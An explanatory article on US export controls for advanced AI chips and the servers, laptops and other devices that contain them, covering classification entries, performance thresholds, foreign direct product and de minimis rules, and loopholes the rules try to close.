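# AI chip export controls: whether they should cover devices that contain the chips, and how the controls are evaded

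## What the chip controls cover

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a government licence before sending the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and it later extended the requirement to several dozen other countries. The requirement is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian goods with possible military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR and decides on licence applications.

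The chip controls already cover devices to a large extent. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that created the controls, listed the chips under one heading and the computers and electronic assemblies that contain them under another, so a server full of restricted chips has needed a licence for China from the start. The remaining question is whether the controls should extend beyond servers to other products that contain a capable processor, such as gaming laptops, cars or robots.

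### From the chip to the server

An AI chip is a processor with thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. Training or running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results, which these chips do far faster than an ordinary computer's central processor. Many AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images for video games. The best-known maker is the Californian company Nvidia, and other chips are often compared with its H100, which came out in 2022.

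The working part of an H100 is a single silicon die of about 814 square millimetres. It sits in a package beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep it in use. The package works only when mounted on a circuit board with power and data connections. In a typical AI server, eight of these boards plug into one larger board, and the same metal case holds ordinary processors, network cards and cooling. Data centre operators stack the servers in racks and wire the racks together so that thousands of chips can work on one model. Nvidia also sells the H100 on a card that fits a standard slot.

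AI chips usually cross borders already mounted on boards or installed in servers, so controls that covered only bare chips would have missed much of the trade from the start.

### Why the United States restricts them

BIS gave mainly military reasons for the 2022 rule. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, to run autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming, and to improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited AI surveillance of Chinese citizens. BIS (2023) put more weight on the AI models themselves, since a model trained on these chips can help design weapons. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS also cited cyber-espionage and disinformation. That rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", because an executive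 order changed the official term.

Nearly all of these uses have civilian counterparts, and the same server can model a warhead or recommend videos. The US controls exports to the whole of China, rather than refusing licences only to military buyers, because it holds that nobody can reliably tell military and civilian buyers apart there. *U.S. Export Controls and China*, from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, describes a Chinese policy of "military-civil fusion", which applies commercial advances in chips and AI to military purposes.

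American sellers bear part of the cost of so broad a rule. In public comments on the 2022 controls, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls the United States imposes alone and meant to keep them as focused as possible. Much of the later redrafting was meant to keep the controls focused while also closing loopholes, but these aims conflict.

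### The parts of a licence requirement

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what the item is, whether its performance exceeds a set threshold, its destination, who will have it (the end user) and what they will do with it (the end use).

BIS gives each entry on its list of controlled goods a code, the export control classification number (ECCN). Advanced chips fall under 3A090, and computers and assemblies containing them fall under 4A090. Other entries, with codes ending in ".z", cover products that belong elsewhere on the list but contain a controlled chip.

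3A090 sets performance limits because an entry for "AI chips" without a numerical threshold would cover a large share of the electronics trade. The next part of this section explains those limits.

The controls are strictest for destinations in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, and for Macau, which the rules name separately. The group has 22 members, including China (which here includes Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea. The licence requirement covers more countries, about 40 before November 2026 and about 45 since, according to the law-firm summary in Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

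A company that needs a licence to export may still get one, depending on how BIS reviews the application. Applicants can expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial" and a licence under a "presumption of approval". Under "case-by-case" review, neither outcome is presumed. In 2023 BIS set a presumption of denial for D:5 countries and Macau, and a presumption of approval for most applications elsewhere. A licence exception lets a company ship without an individual licence if it meets stated conditions.

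The destination rules also apply to goods after they have left the United States. A reexport moves an item from one foreign country to another, an in-country transfer gives it to a new party within one foreign country, and both can need a US licence. Factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's chips, and many servers never enter the United States, so the foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to foreign-made items produced with certain US technology, software or equipment.

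**End user.** Since 17 November 2023, a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in a D:5 country or Macau has needed a licence to receive the chips anywhere in the world. Some exporters doubted that this still applied after a 2025 rule, which BIS chose not to enforce, moved the provision. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS has since confirmed the requirement still applies. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that face separate restrictions.

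Some end uses trigger a licence requirement by themselves. The 2022 rule covers supercomputers in China, and older provisions cover nuclear weapons and missiles. These controls generally depend on what the exporter knows or has reason to know, which makes them the hardest to enforce.

Diversion means sending an item to a destination, user or use other than the one the exporter declared or BIS licensed. Each known method of evading the controls targets one of the five terms.

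### Measuring a chip

The main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which sets out the text of 3A090, defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. One such operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Chip makers by convention count it as two operations in their data sheets, which is where the 2 comes from, so anyone starting from a data-sheet figure can skip the doubling and simply multiply by the bit length.

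TPP accounts for bit length because chips can trade precision for speed. A chip that handles 16-bit numbers at a given rate can often handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so a plain count of operations would make it look twice as powerful at 8 bits. Multiplying by the number of bits cancels out this difference. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

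For the H100, Nvidia's figure is about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

The threshold in 3A090 is 4,800, and the H100's score is more than three times that. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for "sparse" calculations, where the chip skips some of the zeros, but the rule uses the dense figure. As a rough check, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, or 16,000 TPP each.

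A single threshold of this kind has an obvious weakness, since a designer could cut one large chip into several small ones and a buyer could wire them together again. The second measure, performance density, addresses this:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres.

The area counts only logic dies made with a modern (non-planar) type of transistor. A chip falls under the main paragraph, 3A090.a, if it has either a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more together with a performance density of 5.92 or more. The H100's density is about 15,800 ÷ 814, or 19.4. If somebody split the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of around 3,960, below the first limit. But the area would shrink in the same proportion, so the density would stay at 19.4 and all four chips would still be covered under the second test. If the design were split into ten, each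 chip would have a TPP just under 1,600 and meet neither test. The buyer would then have to link ten times as many chips, which would add cost and reduce speed, and the drafters evidently judged this enough of a deterrent.

A second paragraph, 3A090.b, covers a band of weaker chips:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
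| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A note to the entry matters a good deal for consumer products. It excludes a chip from both paragraphs if the chip's TPP is below 4,800 and its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres.

### The rules since 2022

The October 2022 controls applied to exports to China, with a presumption of denial for most license applications. Whether a chip was covered depended on both its performance and its interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips.

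In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test and added a performance density test. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), BIS made the change to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match a restricted one. The same rule widened the list of countries and added the headquarters test.

In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory. The new paragraph, 3A090.c, covers memory with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of package area, but not memory already in the same package as a processor.

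In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have extended chip licensing worldwide, with countries sorted into tiers, and controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models. American companies and allied governments protested, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

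January 2026 brought a step in the other direction, when BIS opened the way to sales of Nvidia's H200 in China.

The latest interim final rule, which binds at once while the agency still takes comments, has been in force since 19 November 2026. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, adds a licence requirement for five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, and limits the computing power that data centres abroad may rent to Chinese-owned companies, a service BIS had treated as outside the EAR since 2009.

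### Licences for the H200

The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 and more memory. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). BIS set the terms a month later in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming denial.

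Several of the conditions protect American customers. The product must already be on sale in the United States, and the exporter must certify that sales to China will neither delay US orders nor use factory capacity that would otherwise serve US users. The combined TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what US customers have received since its launch, which allows one H200 for every two received by US customers. The allowance grows as US sales accumulate.

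Other conditions concern who uses the chips. The exporter must confirm that no military or intelligence user will use them on site or remotely. It must list the intended remote customers with ties to China, Russia or any of six other countries, and describe the site's security. A data centre that rents out the chips may not pass on model weights trained on them to users the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. The chips must also be tested before each shipment. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample in that country and confirm that the chips perform as the application states.

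The laboratory can verify the hardware, but to know what happens after delivery, the exporter relies largely on the Chinese customer's reports about its own screening. BIS promises to check the certifications routinely but does not specify how.

The policy applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Reexports from third countries and sales to Chinese-owned companies located elsewhere stayed under a presumption of denial. A Chinese company might therefore get a licence to install H200s in Shanghai but would probably be refused one for the same chips in its Frankfurt data centre. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

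Beijing has shown little enthusiasm for the offer. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes official pressure on Chinese companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary", and reported plans to cap the number of advanced AI chips they may import.

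## When a control on a chip follows it into a machine

To control servers as well as chips, BIS had to decide what happens to the control on a part once the part is inside a larger product. BIS and the companies it regulates have disagreed about which of several approaches the chip rules use.

### Parts and finished products

The easiest method to apply is to classify the finished product by its own features and ignore its parts, so a washing machine is classified as a washing machine whichever chip it contains. Manufacturers then do not have to trace the export status of every component they buy, but someone who wants a restricted part can import a machine that contains it and remove the part.

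Under a see-through rule, a part keeps its control after assembly, so anyone who exports the machine needs whatever licence the part alone would need. The drawback is that a cheap component can determine where a company may sell an expensive product. A government can instead extend the control only to listed kinds of product that contain the part.

By default, the EAR classifies the finished product. Under section 770.2(b)(1), the exporter of an assembled machine does not need separate licences for the parts inside if they are normal components of such a machine or were not put there to evade a licence requirement. The exclusion for high-bandwidth memory already in the same package as a processor follows this pattern.

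US arms export controls work differently. The State Department administers them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and a component on the ITAR munitions list generally stays under those regulations after a manufacturer builds it into a civilian product. In 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $15 million to settle State Department charges over its foreign sales of civilian airliners whose flight instruments contained a gyroscope chip, the QRS-11, that was then on the list.

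### Computers that contain a restricted chip

For AI chips, BIS chose to list the products that are controlled because of the chips inside them, and the main entry is 4A090. Paragraph 4A090.a covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain a chip at or above the limits in 3A090.a, according to a summary by the law firm Cleary. It therefore covers both a circuit board carrying a single H100 and a server holding eight of them.

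Entry 4A090 covers a computer only if at least one of its chips is powerful enough on its own, as an H100 is. BIS contrasted this with an older entry for powerful computers, 4A003, which uses a different formula to add up the performance of all the processors in a machine. A server can exceed both limits, and one commenter on the 2022 rule complained that exporters had no guidance on which entry applied to a shipment to China.

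Another commenter objected that 4A090 amounted to an ITAR-style see-through rule and was too broad for a civilian product that happened to include one restricted chip. The commenter wanted BIS to apply the default in section 770.2(b)(1) and exempt such computers unless somebody had installed the chip to avoid a licence.

BIS refused the exemption because it would have let companies get around 3A090 by building chips into larger items. It also rejected the label "see-through rule", since 4A090 gives the computer its own classification instead of having the exporter look past it to the chip. BIS argued that adding the chip changes the computer's technical characteristics, which puts the computer in a different entry. Exporters already had to classify ordinary computers in a similar way, based on the performance of the central processor.

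This distinction makes no difference to a company selling servers, which needs the licence either way, but it does matter for other products. BIS told a third commenter that 4A090 covers only general-purpose computers, and gave network security appliances and DNA sequencing appliances as examples of products it does not classify as computers. Exporters of such equipment should classify it without regard to whether it contains a 3A090 chip. Routers and switches are also outside 4A090 because BIS treats them as telecommunications equipment, although a separate category for encryption products may cover some of them.

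Under a true see-through rule, an H100 inside a DNA sequencer would still need a licence for China. Under the list approach, the exporter classifies the whole machine as a sequencer, and the chip's own licence requirement no longer applies. The main remaining safeguard is presumably the evasion proviso in section 770.2(b)(1), which BIS could use against a machine sold as a sequencer that contains eight H100s and very little laboratory equipment. The proviso would be harder to use against a genuine instrument whose buyer later removes the chip.

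### The ".z" paragraphs

Many servers fall outside 4A090 because they also encrypt data. The control list has a separate category for products with encryption, and a general-purpose computer can be classified there instead of in the computer category. If BIS had controlled only 3A090 and 4A090, a server full of H100s might have escaped the chip controls because of its encryption features.

The October 2022 rule used a catch-all to extend the licence requirement to any item elsewhere on the control list that met or exceeded the performance limits in 3A090 or 4A090. Such a server classified under the encryption entry 5A002 kept that classification but needed the same licence as a 4A090 computer.

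Industry commenters called this unprecedented. A company normally uses a product's classification code to determine which licence requirements apply, but under the catch-all, two products with the same code could have different requirements. Several commenters told BIS that their compliance systems could not handle what was in effect a double classification, and that they expected mistakes and trouble at export clearance. Many of the affected products had also been shipping under a licence exception for encryption items. The 2022 rule removed that exception for the more powerful products without giving them a separate code. The commenters asked for new entries, or for separate paragraphs within the existing ones.

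BIS largely agreed. It conceded that the catch-all had departed from standard practice, for example by attaching a licence requirement to entries that did not list one. In October 2023 it replaced the wording with a positive list of nine entries and gave each a new paragraph ending in ".z":

| Entry | What it ordinarily covers |
|---|---|
| 3A001 | Electronic components, including some high-performance chips |
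| 4A003 | Computers above a combined performance limit |
| 4A004 | Computers of unusual design, such as optical computers |
| 4A005 | Equipment for creating or delivering intrusion software |
| 5A002 | Products with strong encryption |
| 5A004 | Equipment for defeating or bypassing encryption and other security |
| 5A992 | Mass-market encryption products |
| 5D002 | Software with strong encryption |
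| 5D992 | Mass-market encryption software |

Paragraph 5A002.z.1, for instance, covers any product described in 5A002.a that also meets or exceeds the limits in 3A090 or 4A090. BIS chose z because no entry was using it, and left the letters in between empty so that the suffix would be the same everywhere. It also changed the export-clearance requirements so that officials could identify these shipments more easily in their data.

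The positive list is easier to follow, but it covers only the product types that BIS thought of. The catch-all would have covered a restricted chip in any product with an entry on the control list, including products not yet designed. BIS accepted narrower coverage to reduce classification errors. That seems reasonable for servers, since the nine entries include those under which servers are usually classified, but the 2023 list provides less coverage of instruments, vehicles and other equipment. Many consumer products are exempt because of the kind of chip they use, as the next section explains.

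### When US law applies to a foreign-made machine

Classification matters only if the EAR apply to the item. They apply to anything in the United States or shipped from it, and to US-origin goods anywhere. A machine made abroad comes under them only through the de minimis rule or a foreign direct product rule. BIS confirmed in 2023 that if neither rule covers the machine, no licence requirement in the EAR applies to it.

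The de minimis rule concerns the share of US content. A foreign manufacturer begins by identifying the US-origin parts in its product. It then keeps only the controlled ones, meaning those that would need a licence if they went to the product's destination on their own. It adds up their fair market value, divides by the price of the finished product and compares the result with a limit:

controlled US share = value of controlled US-origin parts ÷ price of the finished product.

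Section 734.4 of the EAR sets the limit at 25 per cent for most destinations and 10 per cent for a few heavily sanctioned ones, such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba. If the share is above the limit, the whole product is subject to the EAR. China is in the 25 per cent group despite the US arms embargo, so for most goods it gets the same allowance as Germany. Some products get no allowance, including foreign products bound for China that contain US military items and, as Cleary notes, certain foreign chipmaking tools with any US-origin content.

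Because the de minimis limit is a share of value, it can exempt a large amount of computing power if the machine containing the chips is expensive enough. Suppose, using made-up prices, that a restricted chip made in the United States is worth $30,000. Eight of them in a $300,000 foreign-made server account for 80 per cent of its price, far above the limit. A foreign company that builds a $2 million medical scanner could put 16 of the same chips in it, enough for two AI servers, and the controlled share would be only 24 per cent, which is within the limit.

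Companies have to make this calculation separately for the finished foreign-made product before anyone reexports it, even if the part needed no licence on its way to the factory. Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (2024) reports this guidance from BIS, which also warned that a manufacturer that restructures its supply chain to avoid a licence requirement still needs the licence.

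The de minimis rule is of limited use for AI chips because it counts parts of US origin. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so they are foreign-made even though Americans designed them. This is why the foreign direct product rule is so important for controlling them.

That rule has several versions, and the one for advanced computing is in section 734.9(h). The manufacturer first checks whether the item falls under 3A090, 4A090 or one of the ".z" paragraphs. It then checks whether the item is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or comes from a plant that is itself such a product or has a major piece of equipment that is. Finally, it checks the destination. If the item meets all three tests, it is subject to the EAR, and the exporter can then work out whether the shipment needs a licence.

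In practice the production test excludes very few advanced chips. According to Cleary, BIS added a warning to the EAR in December 2024 that companies should presume any chip has passed through at least one qualifying US tool. The destination test excludes even less. In 2023 it covered the several dozen countries with a licence requirement, plus shipments elsewhere for companies headquartered in some of those countries. The AI Diffusion Rule extended it to the whole world in January 2025, and Morrison Foerster note that BIS kept this worldwide scope in November 2026 when it rescinded most of the rest of the rule.

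A chip can be subject to the EAR worldwide without needing a licence for every destination. A chip that goes from Taiwan to Germany is subject to the EAR but will usually need no licence. It stays subject to the EAR in Germany, so BIS already has authority over it if the German owner later sells it to China.

This rule was at issue in a disagreement about the company Megaspeed. In November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List because of concerns about the diversion of AI chips to China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, noticed that BIS had not given them "footnote 4" status, which extends an Entity List restriction to many foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Since TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, he argued, the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy them.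 Tom's Hardware replied in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* that the advanced computing rule already covers such chips wherever TSMC makes them. This seems right for chips above the 3A090 limits, but McGuire's point still holds for weaker foreign-made chips because the advanced computing rule leaves them out.

Commenters on the 2022 rule warned BIS that foreign manufacturers would find the foreign direct product rules hard to apply. One pointed out that such a company now had to know whether its product contained a restricted chip, whether it would end up in an embargoed country, whether it would go into a supercomputer there, and whether any of a list of Chinese companies was involved. BIS answered that a single "no" is usually enough to rule out each version of the rule. It also offered a model certificate that suppliers can use to pass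 the information along.

### De minimis and data centres

The November 2026 rule removes the de minimis allowance for a foreign-made product containing a covered US-origin item only when the person reexporting or transferring it knows that it will go into a data centre whose services to Chinese-owned companies exceed the new limit. Morrison Foerster says this "effectively establishes" a see-through provision. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) stresses that it is enough to have reason to know of the prohibited use "at any point in the chain" of the product's development, production or use.

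This is still narrow compared with the ITAR, because the allowance disappears only for one end use and only for a party that knows of it. A company that sells the $2 million scanner to a hospital keeps the 25 per cent allowance. But "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a manufacturer that avoids finding out what its customer does with the machine is taking a risk. For this one use, BIS has come close to the kind of rule it denied having written in 2023.

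### A server from Taiwan

Take a server with eight H100-class chips. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and another Taiwanese company assembles the server there and sells it to a Malaysian-owned company, which resells it to a buyer in China.

Each chip has an H100's performance, so it falls under 3A090.a. TSMC uses American equipment, and the foreign direct product rule applies worldwide, so the chips are subject to the EAR as soon as they are made. Shipping them to the assembler does not require a licence, because Taiwan is not among the destinations that require one and the assembler has no Chinese parent.

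Once assembled, the server falls under 4A090.a, or under a paragraph such as 5A002.z or 5A992.z if its encryption features put it there. The licence requirement is the same. The assembler cannot avoid the requirement by arguing that the server is a new, Taiwanese product, because a foreign-made 3A090 chip that is subject to the EAR remains so after a company builds it into a foreign-made board, server or other item (National Law Review, 2026).

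Malaysia is one of the five countries BIS added in November 2026, so the sale there now needs a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case and considers, among other things, how effective Malaysia's export controls are and how well its authorities cooperate on enforcement. If the buyer had a US parent, the seller could skip the licence and instead file monthly reports listing details such as the model, the quantity and the parties. A few weeks earlier, this sale would in practice have needed no licence if the seller had no reason to expect a resale to China.

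If the seller knows about the resale, a licence for Malaysia is not enough, because the real destination is China. BIS has also warned, in connection with supercomputers, that selling an item while knowing that a violation is about to occur can itself be a violation.

The resale is a reexport from Malaysia to China and needs its own licence, which the Malaysian company has to apply for even if it has never dealt with an American firm. The company can expect a refusal, because the more lenient review that BIS introduced in January 2026 covers only exports from the United States. An identical server shipped to the Chinese buyer from California would have a better chance of approval.

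The Malaysian company might keep the server and rent out its computing power, but one server is far too small for the data-centre control to apply. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that it takes 95 servers of this kind to pass the threshold of 12 million TPP.

BIS told a commenter that handing an item to a repair company counts as an in-country transfer, because the repairer uses it for a different purpose. By the same logic, so does handing it to another company to store or destroy. Licence exceptions cover many repairs, and having a technician repair a server on the owner's premises is not a transfer as long as the owner keeps control of it.

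Suppose the assembler takes the eight chips out before shipping. The remaining server contains nothing that meets 3A090, so it is an ordinary computer that can usually go to Malaysia or China without a licence, unless the buyer or the use is restricted. The chips still fall under 3A090.a and need the same licences as before. The know-how for putting the machine back together may also need a licence, because in BIS's view even inserting a card in a slot can count as "development" or "production" of a 4A090 computer.

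If the eight chips were weaker, with a TPP of 1,500 each, their combined TPP would be 12,000, about three-quarters of one H100's. But 4A090 does not add up the TPP of separate chips, and none of these would fall under 3A090, so the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule would not apply. Chips that need no licence for China also do not count as controlled content under the de minimis rule. A server assembled in Taiwan from such parts would probably be outside the EAR, and the Malaysian company could resell it to most Chinese buyers.

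A large enough installation of these servers could still fall under BIS's separate control on supercomputers in China, which has its own foreign direct product rule and applies to the performance of the whole system. The limit is 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations per second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. One commenter complained that under this control even a standard laptop could need a licence if somebody used it in a supercomputer.

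If the chips fall in the band between these cases, 3A090.b, the server needs a licence for China, but in 2023 BIS created a licence exception for this band. It let an exporter ship after notifying BIS, and BIS and other agencies had 25 days to object.

If a South Korean company designs a chip as powerful as the H100 and TSMC makes it, the controls apply in nearly the same way as they do to a US-designed chip. The limits in 3A090 concern performance, and the foreign direct product rule depends on US technology and tools, which TSMC uses for Korean customers as well as American ones. The designer's nationality does matter at the foundry. According to Holland & Knight, since November 2026 certain 3A090.a chips have needed a licence for any destination if their designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized" by BIS, and companies headquartered outside Taiwan and a set of allied countries cannot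 get "authorized" status.

However, a chip designed with foreign software and made in a plant without US equipment is not subject to the EAR, and a server containing it would be subject only if controlled US parts made up more than 25 per cent of the server's value. Few such plants can make a chip comparable to the H100 today, but the rule gives foreign manufacturers a reason to want a plant that can.

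### Machines under control and parts that are not

Controls on chipmaking equipment have the opposite problem, because governments restrict the complete machine but a buyer may be able to get the parts. Dean Ball (2025) argued in *Export Control Loopholes*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, that many specialised components of these machines are free of controls and that Chinese companies can use them to rebuild advanced equipment themselves. He said that US and allied firms may even sell China some subcomponents of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Dutch government has blocked sales of the machines themselves to Chinese chipmakers since 2019.

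Ball wanted Washington to press allied governments to close the gap and, if that did not work soon, to apply the foreign direct product rule to foreign-made equipment. BIS had already moved partly in that direction. According to Cleary, the rules of December 2024 and January 2025 cover specially designed parts and accessories for many chipmaking tools when they are destined for certain Chinese chip factories. Ball testified after those rules came out and still considered the gap serious, but he gave no figures for how much equipment Chinese companies have rebuilt.

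The approach that works for AI servers would be harder to apply to lithography machines. Nearly all of an AI server's value to a restricted buyer is in the chips, and many suppliers sell the case, power supplies and ordinary processors. BIS can therefore control one part, the chip, and the products that contain it. A lithography machine depends on lasers, mirrors, motors and sensors from many companies, and some of those parts have other industrial uses. To control the machine through its components, officials would have to decide for each one whether the military risk justifies the lost trade.

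## Laptops, gaming cards, cars and robots

A gaming laptop contains the same kind of processor as an AI server, often from the same company and generation. Entry 4A090 covers general-purpose computers, so a laptop would need a licence for China if its graphics chip fell under 3A090. Current gaming laptops do not need one because BIS wrote an exemption for consumer products into 3A090.

### Products that are not meant for data centres

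The exemption, in Note 2 to the entry, covers products with a TPP below 4,800 whose makers did not design or market them for data centres, whatever their performance density. Note 4, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), extends the exemption to finished machines, so an exempt chip does not bring a computer that contains it under 4A090, or another product under one of the ".z" paragraphs.

As a result, two products with the same silicon can have different legal status. Nvidia uses the AD104, a chip of about 294 square millimetres, in both the L4 data-centre card and the RTX 4070 Ti gaming card. The L4 has a TPP of about 1,940 and a performance density of 6.6, so it falls under 3A090.a. The gaming card is about a third faster, with a TPP of roughly 2,560, but it is exempt.

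The data-centre condition depends on what the maker intended and advertised, not on the buyer's plans. Nvidia's software licence for its GeForce gaming cards forbids most data-centre use, which helps to show that the cards are not meant for it. A Chinese company that ignores this term breaches its contract with Nvidia, but the cards remain exempt. Chip factories and packaging companies, however, must presume that an advanced chip is meant for data centres until they have the evidence that the rules require to show otherwise. This presumption does not apply to companies that sell the finished products.

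### The licence exception for stronger products

A consumer chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090.a, but the exporter can often ship it to China without a licence under the Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) exception. Shortly before the October 2023 rules, Reuters' *Exclusive-US tackles loopholes in curbs on AI chip exports to China* described the idea of blocking some chips just under the old limits and making companies report shipments of others. As a whole, the rules tightened the controls, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023) describes them as an effort to close loopholes.

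BIS set out the procedure in more detail in April 2024. The exporter files a notification giving the product's TPP and performance density, along with a data sheet or other document that shows what the product is for and how the maker markets it. On the 25th calendar day, BIS's online system gives the exporter either a confirmation number for the export declaration or notice that it must apply for a licence. The day count pauses if Congress fails to fund the agency. One notification can cover repeated shipments of the same item to the same end user, up to a stated quantity and value, which may be estimates, but each shipment still needs a purchase order.

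The same rule moved the transactions that need no notification into a companion exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA). According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule for October 17 Advanced Semiconductor*, ACA covers the same products as NAC. It applies to shipments to a number of less restricted countries and to transfers within China. BIS therefore learns who first buys a batch of powerful gaming cards in China, but it receives no notice when that buyer sells them to another Chinese company, even though the later sale can be illegal, for instance if the new owner is a military user.

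If BIS does require a licence, it reviews the application case by case. It made this change in April 2024 because it considered such products "less sensitive" and thought a presumption of denial was unwarranted. The press reported the rule differently. Free Malaysia Today's *US updates export curbs on AI chips, tools to China* (2024), a Reuters story, said the restrictions also applied to laptops containing AI chips, and DIGITIMES (2024) asked whether the chip ban was expanding to high-end laptops.

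Those reports were correct about the wording of the rules but misleading about their effect. Computers with a restricted chip had needed a licence since 2022. The April rule added paragraph 4A090.b to cover computers with chips in the weaker 3A090.b band, because BIS had left those computers out by mistake. Nvidia's fastest laptop chip at the time, the RTX 4090 Laptop, had a TPP of about 2,740, so Note 2 exempted both the chip and the laptops containing it.

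Both the exemption and NAC appear to have survived the November 2026 rule. Holland & Knight list two licence exceptions that BIS removed, both from the AI Diffusion Rule, and neither is NAC or ACA. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) still describes case-by-case review for certain lower-performance items going to China. In May, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had told exporters to seek licences for Chinese-owned companies unless they could use one of the listed exceptions, which include NAC and ACA.

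The November rule limits when exporters can use NAC. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that exporters generally cannot use licence exceptions for data centres that exceed the new limit on service to Chinese-owned companies. Most exceptions are also unavailable for the five countries BIS added. If ACA is one of the unavailable exceptions, a shop in Singapore may now need a licence to import a powerful gaming card. However, the data-centre control applies only to items under 3A090, 4A090 and the ".z" paragraphs, so it would not cover a data centre of any size built entirely from exempt gaming chips.

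### How consumer products score

The TPP of most consumer products can be calculated from their makers' data sheets. Nvidia tends to advertise the sparse 4-bit speed, which is twice the dense speed that the rule uses. The RTX 5090 Laptop, for example, is advertised at 1,824 trillion operations per second, so its dense speed is 912 trillion. Multiplying 912 by 4 bits gives a TPP of about 3,650.

| Product | Peak dense speed, trillions per second | TPP | Memory | Status for China |
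|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Core Ultra 9 288V (thin "AI PC" laptop) | 120 at 8 bits | 960 | 32 GB | Below every limit |
| Nvidia DGX Spark (small AI workstation) | 500 at 4 bits | 2,000 | 128 GB | Exempt under Note 2 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 Laptop (gaming laptop) | 912 at 4 bits | 3,650 | 24 GB | Exempt under Note 2 |
| Nvidia Jetson T5000 (robot computer) | 1,035 at 4 bits | 4,140 | 128 GB | Exempt under Note 2 |
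| Nvidia RTX 5090 (desktop gaming card) | 1,676 at 4 bits | 6,700 | 32 GB | Controlled, NAC possible |
| Nvidia H100 (data-centre chip) | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,800 | 80 GB | Controlled |

Intel's figure combines the laptop's central processor, graphics unit and dedicated AI unit, because the rule counts all the processing units on a chip. Nvidia also sells a version of the T5000's chip for cars, and Chinese carmakers such as Li Auto and Zeekr have put it in their vehicles.

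The gaming laptop is exempt only because of the data-centre condition. Its graphics chip measures about 378 square millimetres, which gives a density of 9.7, above the 5.92 that would put it under 3A090.a if Nvidia marketed it for servers. The DGX Spark is harder to judge because it sits on a desk but shares a brand name with Nvidia's data-centre servers, and Nvidia promotes it to developers who will later move their work to a data centre.

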